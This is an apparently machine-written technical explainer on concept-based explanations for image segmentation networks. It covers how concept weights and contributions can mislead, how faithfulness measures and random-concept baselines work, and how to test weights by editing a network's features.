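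Reviewers usually ask about a region, such as a whole road or a wrongly labelled strip. Suppose the road in a photograph covers 100 patches. Asphalt scores 0.8 in all of them, lane marking scores 0.9 in 10 patches, kerb scores 0.5 in 20 patches, and every other score is zero. If the weights are 1.5 for asphalt, 2 for lane marking and −1 for kerb, then over the whole road asphalt contributes 120, lane marking 18 and kerb −10. Lane marking has the largest weight but contributes less than a sixth as much as asphalt. In the 10 patches with lane markings, however, lane marking contributes 18 and asphalt only 12. To explain an error, an analyst should therefore add up the contributions over only the wrongly labelled patches. Dividing a sum by the number of patches makes regions of different sizes comparable.

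Averaging contributions over a dataset can hide a concept's effect because positive and negative contributions cancel. A concept that adds 2 to the logit in half of the patches and subtracts 2 in the other half has an average contribution of zero. If the analyst standardised the scores, every concept has an average score of zero over the training set, so its average contribution is also zero. Averaging the absolute contributions avoids this problem.

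| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | $w_{kj}$ | How much would the logit of class k change if only this score rose by one unit? |
| Contribution at a pixel | $w_{kj}\,c_j(p)$ | How much did this concept add to the logit here? |
| Contribution summed over a region R | $\sum_{p\in R} w_{kj}\,c_j(p)$ | Which concepts account for the logits across this road, tumour or mistake? |
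| Average absolute contribution over n positions | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \lvert w_{kj}\,c_j(p)\rvert$ | Which concepts usually move this class's logit the most? |

A concept can be important across a dataset and still be irrelevant to a particular error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, give an example from a bird classifier whose concepts are either on or off. They ranked the concepts by importance for one species, Bewick's wren. In correctly classified photographs, the top five had the values 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, but in a misclassified photograph they were 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Four of the five changed, but the most important concept, which roughly separates land birds from water birds, was on in both cases, so it can't explain the mistake.

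Contributions also depend on what counts as zero. Suppose the average scores in the dataset are 0.3 for asphalt, 0.05 for lane marking and 0.1 for kerb. If the analyst subtracts these averages from the scores in the first example, the contributions become 0.75, 0.9 and −0.1, and the bias becomes −0.05. The logit is still 1.5, but lane marking now contributes more than asphalt. The original contributions are relative to a pixel where every concept is absent, and the new ones are relative to an average pixel. Standardised scores always use the average pixel as the baseline. The analyst should tell the reader which baseline the explanation uses.

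### Different weights, same predictions

Weights depend on the units of the scores. If the analyst records lane-marking scores in per cent, the score of 0.5 becomes 50 and the weight of 2.0 becomes 0.02, but the contribution is still 1.0. This is another reason to standardise the scores before the fit.

A model that learns its concept scores and weights together has more freedom than this. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a classifier whose labels depend on some underlying variables z through a softmax with weights W\*. They prove that a network with enough dimensions, trained as well as possible, recovers these variables only up to a linear mixture:

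$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*$$

Here h(z) is the network's features, A is the matrix that mixes the variables, U is the fitted weights, and ν(z) is the part of the features that doesn't affect the output. Different matrices A give the same predictions because the weights U compensate for them. Each feature matches one variable, apart from order and scale, only under extra conditions, including features that are never negative and a preference for small values. The procedure described here avoids the mixing because the analyst fixes the scores before fitting the weights, but the weights can then be no more meaningful than those scores.

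Softmax allows another change. Suppose road has the weights from the first example and pavement has weights and a bias of zero. The analyst now adds −2.0 to both asphalt weights, −2.0 to both lane-marking weights and 3.0 to both kerb weights:

| Concept | Road, before | Pavement, before | Road, after | Pavement, after | Road minus pavement, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
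| Lane marking | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Kerb | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

At the same pixel, the logits are now −0.5 for road and −2.0 for pavement. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability of road is still 0.82. But someone who reads only the new road weights would conclude that lane markings are irrelevant and that kerbs are evidence for road.

The same happens with any number of classes. Adding a vector v to every class's weights adds v · c to every logit at a pixel, and the softmax output doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

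*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses this fact in a proof: if two sets of logits give equal softmax outputs, only the differences between their logits must match. In a layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, adding the same constant to every logit does change the outputs.

A penalty on the weights picks one of the equivalent versions based on the size of the weights, not their meaning. For lane marking, the weight pairs (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −2) have the same sum of absolute values, so an absolute-value penalty treats them equally, while a squared penalty is lowest for (1, −1). With many classes, the absolute-value penalty shifts each concept's weights until their median is zero. A weight of zero for "sky" may therefore mean only that the concept affects sky the same way it affects a typical class.

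Duplicate concepts cause the third ambiguity. Suppose the vocabulary contains both "asphalt" and "tarmac", and their scores are identical everywhere. The layer can give them weights of 1.5 and 0, or 3 and −1.5, or any other pair that adds up to 1.5, without changing its output. In the second case, the explanation would list tarmac as evidence against road. Exact duplicates are rare, but concepts that nearly always occur together cause much the same problem. A related problem arises when a concept is missing from the vocabulary and another concept gets its weight instead.

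Using contributions instead of weights solves only the problem of units. Contributions still change if we add the same vector to every class's weights or move weight between duplicate concepts. For example, with weights of 3 for asphalt and −1.5 for tarmac, asphalt contributes 2.4 at the example pixel and tarmac contributes −1.2.

### A published case: pain in sheep

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, describe a similar ambiguity in their own model, a concept bottleneck that classifies photographs of sheep's faces as showing no, moderate or severe pain. Its eight concepts, taken from a clinical scale for trained observers, are three ear positions, two eye states and three nose shapes. For each ear, eye or nose in the photograph, the model scores the concepts for that part, and these scores sum to one. It then passes the highest score for each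 concept to a linear layer.

If the three ear scores $z_m$ add up to one, we can add any constant a to all three ear weights and subtract it from the bias:

$$\sum_m (w_m + a)\,z_m + (b-a) = \sum_m w_m z_m + b$$

Because the logit doesn't change, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán say that their weights are identified only up to a constant for each part of the face, and that the signs of the raw weights are meaningless. They subtract the average weight within each part before reporting them, and warn against comparing an ear weight with a nose weight. The equation is exact when the model finds one region of each kind, but if one ear is flat and the other rotated, the two highest scores can add up to more than one. Subtracting the average is safe in either case because it preserves the differences between ear positions.

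The table shows their centred ear weights, from the mildest position to the worst, with two columns of differences added.

| Ear position | No pain | Moderate pain | Severe pain | Severe minus none | Moderate minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.107 | +0.135 | −0.113 | −0.220 | +0.028 |
| Rotated | +0.002 | +0.568 | +0.022 | +0.020 | +0.566 |
| Flipped | −0.109 | −0.702 | +0.091 | +0.200 | −0.593 |

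The model was given no information about which ear positions indicate more pain. In each of the first three columns, the largest weight is on the ear position that the clinical scale assigns to that level of pain, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the model recovered the order of severity by itself. But the three pain levels share a softmax, so adding the same vector to all three columns would change the weights without changing any prediction. Subtracting one column from another removes this ambiguity, but centring the ear weights within each column does not.

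The differences only partly support their conclusion. Between severe pain and no pain, they rise in the expected order, from −0.220 for flat ears to +0.200 for flipped ears. Between moderate pain and no pain, however, flipped ears are the strongest evidence for no pain. Both results are uncertain because the dataset has only 34 flipped ears and 24 images of severe pain, and the weights are averages over five training runs, reported without intervals.

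The nose weights have a different problem. The largest weight towards "no pain", +0.619, belongs to the most severe nose shape, a supposed sign of severe pain. The annotators marked this shape only once in the whole dataset. In 12 test images, the model assigned it to six of the 11 noses, and the annotators had marked all six as relaxed. The layer had enough scores to fit the weight, but the scores did not measure the named shape. In one pain-free sheep that the model classified correctly, the shape's score contributed +0.306 to the logit for no pain.

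Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained a version without the labels for ear, eye and nose states. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true pain levels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), barely changed, from 0.524 to 0.528, but the accuracy of the named states fell from 0.801 to 0.109. The second model's weights would look just as readable in the same table, although its concept names were mostly wrong.

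### Contributions in a segmentation system

For a current example of contributions in segmentation, we can return to *CFM*. It computes features for each patch with a version of CLIP. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites features as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, then approximates the features at patch p:

$$r(p) = \sum_j a_j(p)\,d_j + d_0$$

Here $d_j$ is the dictionary vector of concept j, $a_j(p)$ is its activation, which plays the role of the concept score, and $d_0$ is a constant vector. The dictionary has 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in an average patch. The patch receives the label k whose text vector $t_k$ has the highest cosine similarity to r(p). The contribution of concept j to that label is

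$$a_j(p)\,\cos(d_j, t_k)$$

A bar chart beside the mask shows the largest contributions for a chosen segment. To sharpen borders, a version of CFM enlarges the activation maps to full resolution before applying the same formula at each pixel.

The explanations reduce accuracy only slightly. CFM's mean IoU over eight benchmarks was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for CLIP-DINOiser, the opaque system it builds on. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, CFM scored 38.5% and CLIP-DINOiser 39.4%.

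CFM discovers its concepts instead of taking them from a predefined vocabulary. Training produces unnamed dictionary vectors, and CFM names each one after the closest entry in a large word list. A reviewer can see what "lane marking" contributed only if the dictionary happens to contain that concept. The names can also be wrong, because a fine-grained concept often represents only what it adds to a broader one. For example, the vector for "baked potato" by itself was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. It got the right name after the researchers added the vectors of its broader concepts, such as "potatoes". The bar for a narrow concept should likewise be read as an addition to the bars of its broader concepts.

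The bars are not quite the terms of the score that decides the label. That score is

$$\cos(r(p), t_k) = \frac{1}{\lVert r(p)\rVert}\Big[\sum_j a_j(p)\,\lVert d_j\rVert \cos(d_j,t_k) + \lVert d_0\rVert\cos(d_0,t_k)\Big]$$

If all the dictionary vectors have the same length, the bars rank the concepts at a patch correctly, but they leave out the constant vector's contribution. The divisor $\lVert r(p)\rVert$ also varies from patch to patch, so it affects the total when someone adds up contributions over a segment.

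The location of the evidence is also somewhat uncertain, because CFM averages each patch's features with those of similar patches before it computes the activations. A contribution shown at one patch may therefore partly reflect evidence elsewhere in the image. The averaging is hard to remove because, in one comparison, the mean IoU fell from 41.4% to 28.3% without it.

### Contrasts, groups and intervals

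Comparing two classes removes the ambiguity from softmax. The contribution of concept j to class k against class m is

$$(w_{kj}-w_{mj})\,c_j(p)$$

In the road example, this gives 1.2, 1.0 and −0.2 both before and after the common vector is added. The same approach works for CFM, using the difference between two cosine similarities instead of two weights. A concept such as "vehicle" may have a long bar for "car" even though it is just as similar to "truck", in which case the difference would be close to zero.

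Twenty classes form 190 pairs, which is too many to inspect, so the analyst can start with the pairs that the network confuses most often. For a single pixel, the useful comparison is between the winning class and the runner-up. Zhou and Klindt instead subtract each concept's average weight over all classes. The resulting centred weights are more compact, with one fixed number per concept and class, but they compare each class with the average of all classes. A concept that separates road from sky can therefore get a large centred weight for road even if it does nothing to separate road from pavement.

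For correlated concepts, the remedy is to add up the contributions within a group. "Asphalt" and "tarmac" together contribute 1.2 to the example pixel, whether their weights are 1.5 and 0 or 3 and −1.5. The group's total is also easier to estimate than its members' weights. In an ordinary least-squares fit with two standardised concepts whose correlation is r,

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_1+w_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+r)}$$

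where n is the number of independent rows and σ² is the variance of the error. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each weight is about seven times that of their sum. The data then determine the joint effect of the two concepts well, but say little about how to divide it between them.

The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the weights, because otherwise it is too easy to hide an embarrassing weight in a group. Correlation between concept maps is a good starting point for choosing them, but it cannot distinguish synonyms from different things that occur together. For example, grouping "lane marking" with "asphalt" would hide a distinction that a reviewer of a driving system probably cares about. It would be better to collect images where only one of them appears, such as unmarked asphalt roads and concrete roads with painted lanes.

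*CFM* builds groups automatically. It links a narrow concept to a broader one if the broader concept is active in at least 75% of the cases where the narrow one is, with stronger activations counting more. The researchers used a language model to check 1,000 of these links from example images. The model rated both concepts coherent in 727 pairs. It identified one concept as clearly broader in 376 pairs, and its choice matched CFM's in 300 of those. Because of these errors, a person should review the groups before using them in an explanation.

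Even a contrast between well-chosen groups can depend on a few unusual photographs. A bootstrap over images estimates this uncertainty:

1. Draw images at random from the training set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. Keep all the patches of each image together.
2. Repeat the whole fit on this sample, including the scaling of the scores and the choice of penalty.
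3. Record the contrasts and group totals that the explanation will report.
4. Do this about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Resampling should keep frames from one drive or scans of one patient together, as in the data split. Resampling individual patches would make the intervals too narrow. In the earlier example, 409,600 patches were equivalent to about 1,000 independent rows, so the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about 20.

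With a sparse penalty, the intervals for individual weights can be hard to interpret. If half of the fits give "asphalt" a weight of 1.5 and "tarmac" a weight of 0, and the other half do the reverse, both intervals run from 0 to 1.5. Both concepts then look unreliable, even though their weights sum to 1.5 in every fit. It helps to report how often each concept gets a non-zero weight, along with the interval for its group's total weight.

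The analyst should also count the images that contain each rare concept. If a concept is visible in only one of 50 photographs, that photograph is missing from about 36% of the samples. If the same images were used to train the concept vectors, the analyst should refit those vectors for each sample, because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the scores. Even a narrow interval doesn't show that a concept is named correctly. In the sheep model, the weight for the most severe nose shape could be stable across samples because the scorer labeled so many relaxed noses as that shape.

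## Measuring how well the layer matches the network

The first test of a surrogate is how closely it matches the network on images that were not used to fit it. The annotators' masks are needed here only to find the network's mistakes. For a replacement, the same comparison shows how much the new model differs from the old one.

### Comparing two masks

The simplest measure is pixel agreement, the share of pixels to which the layer and the network give the same label. It is misleading for rare classes. Suppose the network marks 500 of the 10,000 pixels in a photograph as lesion and the layer marks none. They agree on the other 9,500 pixels, or 95%, but the intersection over union (IoU) of their lesion masks is 0/500 = 0. The background masks have an IoU of 0.95, so even the average over both classes, 0.475, doesn't reveal that the layer missed the lesion entirely. The analyst should report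 the IoU of each class.

If neither mask contains a lesion, the IoU is 0/0. One way to avoid this is to add up the overlaps and the combined areas over all test images before dividing, but large lesions then count for more than small ones.

A layer that works on patches can't follow borders exactly, so some of the mismatch comes from the grid. To estimate how much, the analyst can average the network's own probabilities over each patch, enlarge them to full size and compute the IoU with the network's original mask. If that IoU is 0.85 for "road" and the layer reaches 0.82, using concepts adds very little to the mismatch. If the layer reaches only 0.40, either the vocabulary or the linear form is inadequate.

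A good IoU for the concept maps doesn't by itself show that the layer matches the network. Kazmierczak and colleagues, who measured how well such maps locate the named parts, caution that accurate segmentation alone doesn't make a concept model reliable.

### Agreement on the network's mistakes

If the layer and the network each label 90% of the pixels correctly in a two-class task, they may agree on as few as 80%, which happens when they never mislabel the same pixel. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82%, because both would be right on 81% of the pixels and both wrong on 1%. An agreement of 82% is therefore no sign that the layer imitates the network. A layer that reproduced the annotators' masks perfectly would agree with this network on 90% of the pixels without sharing any of its mistakes.

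The analyst should therefore also report the share of the network's mislabeled pixels where the layer gives the same wrong label. If the layer and the network make mistakes independently, this share is only 10%. A reviewer who wants to know why a network labels shaded pavement as road needs this share more than the overall agreement.

A surrogate can also miss what the network does better than simpler models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict a number and measured fidelity as the share of variance in the network's output that a linear surrogate explains. Some surrogates scored high but did not recover the network's improvement over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. To check for this in segmentation, the analyst can fit a second linear layer to the annotators' masks, using the same concept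 scores, and compare the surrogate with the network on the pixels that the network gets right and the second layer gets wrong. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on those pixels, it doesn't explain the network's advantage.

Fidelity also looks better when the analyst leaves out the hard cases. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this openly with image classifiers in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*. Their method sends each image either to one of several simple models over concepts or to a leftover, uninterpretable network, which tends to get the harder images. They stopped adding simple models once these covered at least 90% of the images or the leftover network's accuracy fell below 70%. When a surrogate covers only some images or classes, its fidelity should be reported with the share of pixels covered.

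### Comparing probabilities

Two models can give a pixel the same label with very different confidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference, averaged over n pixels:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_p\sum_k q_k(p)\,\ln\frac{q_k(p)}{r_k(p)}$$

Here $q_k(p)$ is the network's probability for class k at pixel p and $r_k(p)$ is the layer's. If road and pavement are the only classes, and the network gives road a probability of 0.55 while the layer gives it 0.99, both label the pixel as road, but the divergence is 1.39. The divergence has no upper limit, so a few pixels where the layer is confidently wrong can dominate the average.

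Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, instead use a bounded distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the road example it is 0.44. They applied it to seven methods that discover their own concepts, on a classifier for everyday objects. The method that matched the classifier's labels most often matched them on 99.7% of the test images, but its average distance was 0.384. The smallest average distance was 0.195, from a method that matched the labels on 99.2% of the images.

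Kumar and Ahuja also measure the average absolute error of the logits over all classes. Errors in unlikely classes barely change the probabilities, since logits of −5 and −10 both become probabilities near zero when another class has a high logit. The logit average includes these errors, but it gives the winning class no more weight than any other. As when fitting to logits, the analyst should first subtract the mean logit at each pixel from both sets of logits.

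### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an influential measure of whether a set of concepts is sufficient. They split a trained classifier into a first part, which computes features, and a second part, which turns features into class probabilities. A separate function g learns to rebuild the features from the concept scores, and the second part of the classifier then makes a prediction from the rebuilt features. The completeness score is

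$$\eta=\frac{A_c-a}{A_f-a}$$

where $A_c$ is the best accuracy that any g can achieve, $A_f$ is the classifier's own accuracy, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. With ten equally common classes, a is 0.1. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and the predictions from rebuilt features are right 74% of the time, the score is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8.

The score applies to the set of concepts as a whole, which matters when concepts are informative only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs yes when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, leaving out one concept reduces the score from 1 to 0.

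The score doesn't measure whether the rebuilt predictions repeat the network's mistakes. It compares both sets of predictions with the true labels, so the rebuilt predictions can score 1 without sharing any mistake with the network. It also doesn't test the weights in the explanation, because g learns its own way of combining the concept scores. In the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, g was a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, which the explanation doesn't show.

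Unequal class sizes cause another problem. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) simplifies the main term of the score for a single concept c and a prediction h that are both either +1 (yes) or −1 (no):

$$S=\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid c=\ell]\,\big|\;P(c=\ell)$$

This is the best accuracy with which anyone can guess the prediction from the concept. Suppose 30% of patches contain lane markings, and the network labels 95% of those patches and 60% of the others as road. The averages of h are then 0.9 and 0.2, and S = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.705. But someone who always guesses "road" is also right 70.5% of the time. If the baseline is random guessing, the concept appears to be 41% complete (0.205/0.5 = 0.41). If the baseline is the most common class, the score is zero, even though the network assigns the road label much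 more often where there are lane markings. The first score is too high and the second too low, because S exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common class only when the concept changes the best guess.

Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of this kind on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's last layer. They then randomised the importance of each concept, and finally the concept vectors too. The table shows how often the predictions obtained from each explanation matched the classifier's. For the last column, they computed the logits directly from the explanation's vectors and importances, without training anything.

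| Explanation | Completeness-style measure | Direct linear measure |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own last layer | 9.0% | 100% |
| Correct vectors, random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% |
| Random vectors and importances | 97.6% | 1.3% |

The completeness-style measure ranked the random explanation far above the perfect one. Some g should be able to recover the labels from the classifier's own logits, so the 9.0% probably reflects a failure to train g. With a different training loss, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations. A score that depends so much on how well g trains is a poor basis for comparing vocabularies. Counting labels can also be misleading, since the average distance between the probabilities in the second row was 0.862.

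For a fitted linear layer, the analyst can avoid g altogether by running the layer with the weights that the reader will see.

### An exact match under any names

Even the direct measures can give a perfect result for a meaningless explanation. If a segmentation network ends in a linear layer, its logits are Uz plus constants, where z holds the d features at a pixel just before that layer and U holds one vector of weights per class. Suppose the concept scores are also linear in these features, c = Cz, with one row of C per concept, as they are in Benou and Riklin Raviv's concept layer.

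If C has rank d, the scores preserve everything in the features. This requires at least d concepts, d of them with vectors that are not combinations of one another. The pseudoinverse C⁺ then recovers the features from the scores, because C⁺C is the identity matrix. Setting W = UC⁺ gives

$$Wc = UC^{+}Cz = Uz$$

The layer reproduces the network's logits exactly at every pixel, so pixel agreement, IoU, divergence and agreement on mistakes are all perfect. No step in the derivation used the names of the concepts.

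A case with two features shows how this works. Let the road logit be $3z_1+z_2$. An analyst scores two absurd concepts, "teapot" as $z_1+z_2$ and "Roman law" as $z_1-z_2$. Then

$$2(z_1+z_2)+1(z_1-z_2)=3z_1+z_2$$

so a layer with a weight of 2 for "teapot" and 1 for "Roman law" matches the road logit everywhere.

Standardising the scores doesn't affect the exact match, since the weights and the bias can compensate for it. Squeezing the scores to between 0 and 1 breaks the match, because a linear layer can't undo the squeezing. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can still recover the original output exactly if it first inverts the squeezing function, but then it is no longer a plain linear layer.

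Fewer than d concepts can be enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that m random concept vectors can suffice if the features vary in only m directions. A particular head may need fewer still, because the layer only has to reproduce the directions that separate the classes. Only one direction separates lesion from background, so a single concept vector that points the same way gives a perfect match, whether or not its name has anything to do with lesions.

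### Random-concept baselines

The analyst can test how much the choice of concepts contributes to the match by repeating the procedure with random, meaningless concepts. Everything else stays the same, including the number of concepts, the scaling, the penalty, the number of non-zero weights and the test images. If the layer still matches the network just as well, its high fidelity is not evidence for the named concepts.

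How to make meaningless concepts depends on the source of the scores. For probes, Schmalwasser and colleagues draw the entries of each concept vector from a normal distribution. For scores that come from text, the analyst can substitute random words. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a version for bird photographs that puts "bird" before each word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the object detector more likely to respond to the phrase in at least some of the pictures.

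*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) compared random dictionary phrases with concepts that a language model wrote for each task. Both classifiers used CLIP scores and a linear layer without a sparsity penalty. The table gives their accuracy and that of a linear layer on all 512 CLIP features.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases (%) | Named concepts (%) | All features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
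| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| UCF-101, human actions | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |

On three of the five datasets, relevant concepts added less than three percentage points. They helped much more on birds, where species differ in small details. A vocabulary size that gives a fair test on one task can therefore give a weak test on another, so each segmentation network needs its own baseline.

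Wang and Paschke summarise the comparison as a relative gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{named}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the single layer's gain is 1.9%. Their own model, which is unrelated to the segmentation method CFM, replaces that layer with a tree of decisions, each using only a few of the concepts. Its gain is 19.8%, almost entirely because its accuracy with random phrases falls to 76.46%. Its accuracy with named concepts is 91.59%, hardly higher than the single layer's. Restricting the concepts behind each decision made accuracy depend more on the vocabulary, without lowering accuracy with named concepts on this dataset.

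A short list of concepts is not always a safeguard. In the random-word experiments on birds, VLG-CBM could still predict the species correctly from only one or two meaningless concepts. The detector had searched each training picture only for the phrases assigned to that picture's species, so a phrase such as "bird pizza" could become a label for the species. An analyst who uses a detector to label concepts should search every image for the whole vocabulary.

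A different test keeps the concept scores but replaces the fitted layer with a rule known to be correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with computer-drawn objects whose class depends on shape, colour and texture. When they learned the concept vectors from abstract patterns, the fitted classifier was right on every test image, but the correct rule was right on only 21% using the same scores. With concept labels from an object detector, the correct rule was right on 4%, compared with about 3% for guessing. The fitted classifier had learned to compensate for scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after. Few classes in a street scene have such a rule, but a medical class with a formal checklist might.

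*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested a smaller change than switching to random concepts, using a language model to write a second vocabulary for the same ImageNet classifier. The new list had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy was 71.89% instead of 71.95%. But the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably, so a good match doesn't single out one explanation.

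There is little evidence of this kind for segmentation. *ConceptVAE* (2025), a method for ultrasound images of the heart, comes closest. It fits a linear convolution from a network's frozen features to a coarse mask, then repeats the fit using a network with random parameters. The features meant to capture content and those meant to capture style gave clearly different errors in the trained network, but almost the same errors in the random one. This baseline tests whether training the network made a difference, but not the names of any concepts, and the target was the annotators' masks.

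### Making the match depend on the vocabulary

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tests image classifiers in which two linear maps collapse into one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear concept models stayed above 85% accuracy even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law.

The vocabulary mattered more when a two-layer network computed the concept scores. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points and made it vary more between training runs. Accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so meaningless concepts still carried a lot of information about the class. The two-layer network also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Also training the last layer to imitate an ordinary linear classifier raised it to about 85.5%.

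*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also proposes a way to judge a vocabulary before fitting anything. A vision-language model scores every concept on an image, and the analyst standardises the scores, keeps the 100 highest and converts them into shares $s_j$ with a softmax. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{100}s_j\ln s_j$$

Entropy reaches its maximum of ln 100, or 4.61, when all 100 concepts score equally, and is lower when a few concepts stand out. A relevant vocabulary should therefore have lower entropy than an irrelevant one. The table compares relevant concepts with Roman law terms for four vision-language models.

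| Scoring model | ImageNet subset: relevant | ImageNet subset: Roman law | Birds: relevant | Birds: Roman law | Scenes: relevant | Scenes: Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.305 | 4.491 | 3.077 | 4.505 |
| SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.463 | 4.534 | 4.512 | 4.539 |
| CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.482 | 4.472 |
| FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.459 | 4.533 | 4.534 | 4.531 |

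The paper describes a clear separation across all models and datasets, but its numbers support this only for SAIL and, by small margins, SigLIP. With CLIP on the bird photographs, the Roman law terms had lower entropy than the annotated bird attributes.

The test was also weak at finding individual bad concepts. In a vocabulary of three quarters bird attributes and one quarter random words, only 17.9% of the concepts removed to lower the entropy were random words. Removing concepts at random gave 13.7%, which is puzzling because the expected figure is about 25%. Before using the test to prune a vocabulary, an analyst should add some random words and check whether the test removes them first.

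## Testing the weights by changing the network's features

A surrogate can match every mask a network produces and still give weight to the wrong concepts. Suppose asphalt and lane markings always occur together in a set of street photographs, so their scores are equal everywhere. In one network the road logit is twice the asphalt score, and in another it is twice the lane-marking score. Both networks give the same logits on every photograph, so fitting a surrogate to either one produces the same weights. If those weights are 2 for lane marking and 0 for asphalt, they are correct only for the second network. No fidelity measure on these photographs can reveal the error, but a photograph of a road without markings would.

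To find out what a network depends on, the analyst has to change the feature map or the image and run the network again. The linear layer predicts how the logits should change, and the analyst compares that prediction with the actual change.

### Removing a concept from the feature map

The test removes one concept's direction from the features and runs the rest of the network on what remains:

1. Run the image through the network up to the layer that supplies the concept scores, and store the feature map f(p).
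2. Scale the concept vector to length 1 and call it u. The product u · f(p) measures how far the features at position p extend in the concept's direction.
3. Average this product over positions where the concept is absent, and call the average m.
4. In the chosen region, replace the features with

$$f'(p) = f(p) - \big(u\cdot f(p) - m\big)\,u$$

5. Run the remaining layers, usually the decoder, on the edited map.
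6. Compute all the concept scores again from the edited map and put them through the linear layer.
7. Compare the two changes over the pixels of interest, using the difference between two classes' logits.

Step 3 matters because u · f(p) is rarely 0 where the concept is absent. If it averages 5 on lane markings and 3 on bare asphalt, setting it to 0 puts it well below the average for bare asphalt.

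In step 6, the analyst needs all the scores because concept vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for lane marking and asphalt have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. An edit along the lane-marking vector that lowers the lane-marking score by 0.8 then lowers the asphalt score by 0.4. If the weights for road against pavement are 2.0 for lane marking and 1.5 for asphalt, the layer predicts that the logit difference will drop by 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. If the network's logit difference drops by only 0.3, the network depends on the lane-marking direction much less than the weights imply.

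The analyst can edit the features in one region and measure the effect in another. In the photograph of the horse and the hurdle, the analyst can remove the concept "hurdle" at the hurdle and measure the change in the logits on the horse. A layer that uses only local scores predicts no change on the horse, so any change measured there comes from context that the layer missed.

Edits along random directions are a useful baseline only if they are as large as the concept edits. In a space of 512 features, a random direction accounts on average for 1/512 of the features' squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Instead of removing it, the analyst should move the features at each position along the random direction by the same distance that the concept edit moved them.

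The network's output may change only slightly even when the weights are correct, for at least two reasons. In a U-Net, an edit at the end of the encoder leaves copies of the concept in the skip connections. Editing a late decoder layer avoids this. The concept may also occupy more than one direction in the features. To check, the analyst can train a new probe on the edited features and see whether it still detects lane markings.

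The test can be worthless when the features come from just before a final linear convolution. The earlier example of a concept layer, with weights of 2 for "teapot" and 1 for "Roman law", equalled the road logit for all possible features, including edited ones, so removing "teapot" changes the network's logit exactly as the concept layer predicts. The test can contradict such a concept layer only if the features come from earlier in the network, where the remaining computation is nonlinear. Even then, it tests a concept's direction, not whether the concept's name is correct.

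### Features unlike any the network has seen

An edited feature map may be impossible to produce from any photograph. For instance, many layers end in a ReLU, so their outputs are never negative, but subtracting a direction can make them negative. The decoder still returns a mask, but that mask is poor evidence of how the decoder processes features from real photographs.

The analyst can measure how unusual the edited features are by comparing their distance to the nearest real features with the usual distance between real features. The analyst can also remove the concept gradually, for example a quarter at a time. The result of the full edit is more credible if the logit falls steadily than if nothing changes until the last step, when the mask collapses.

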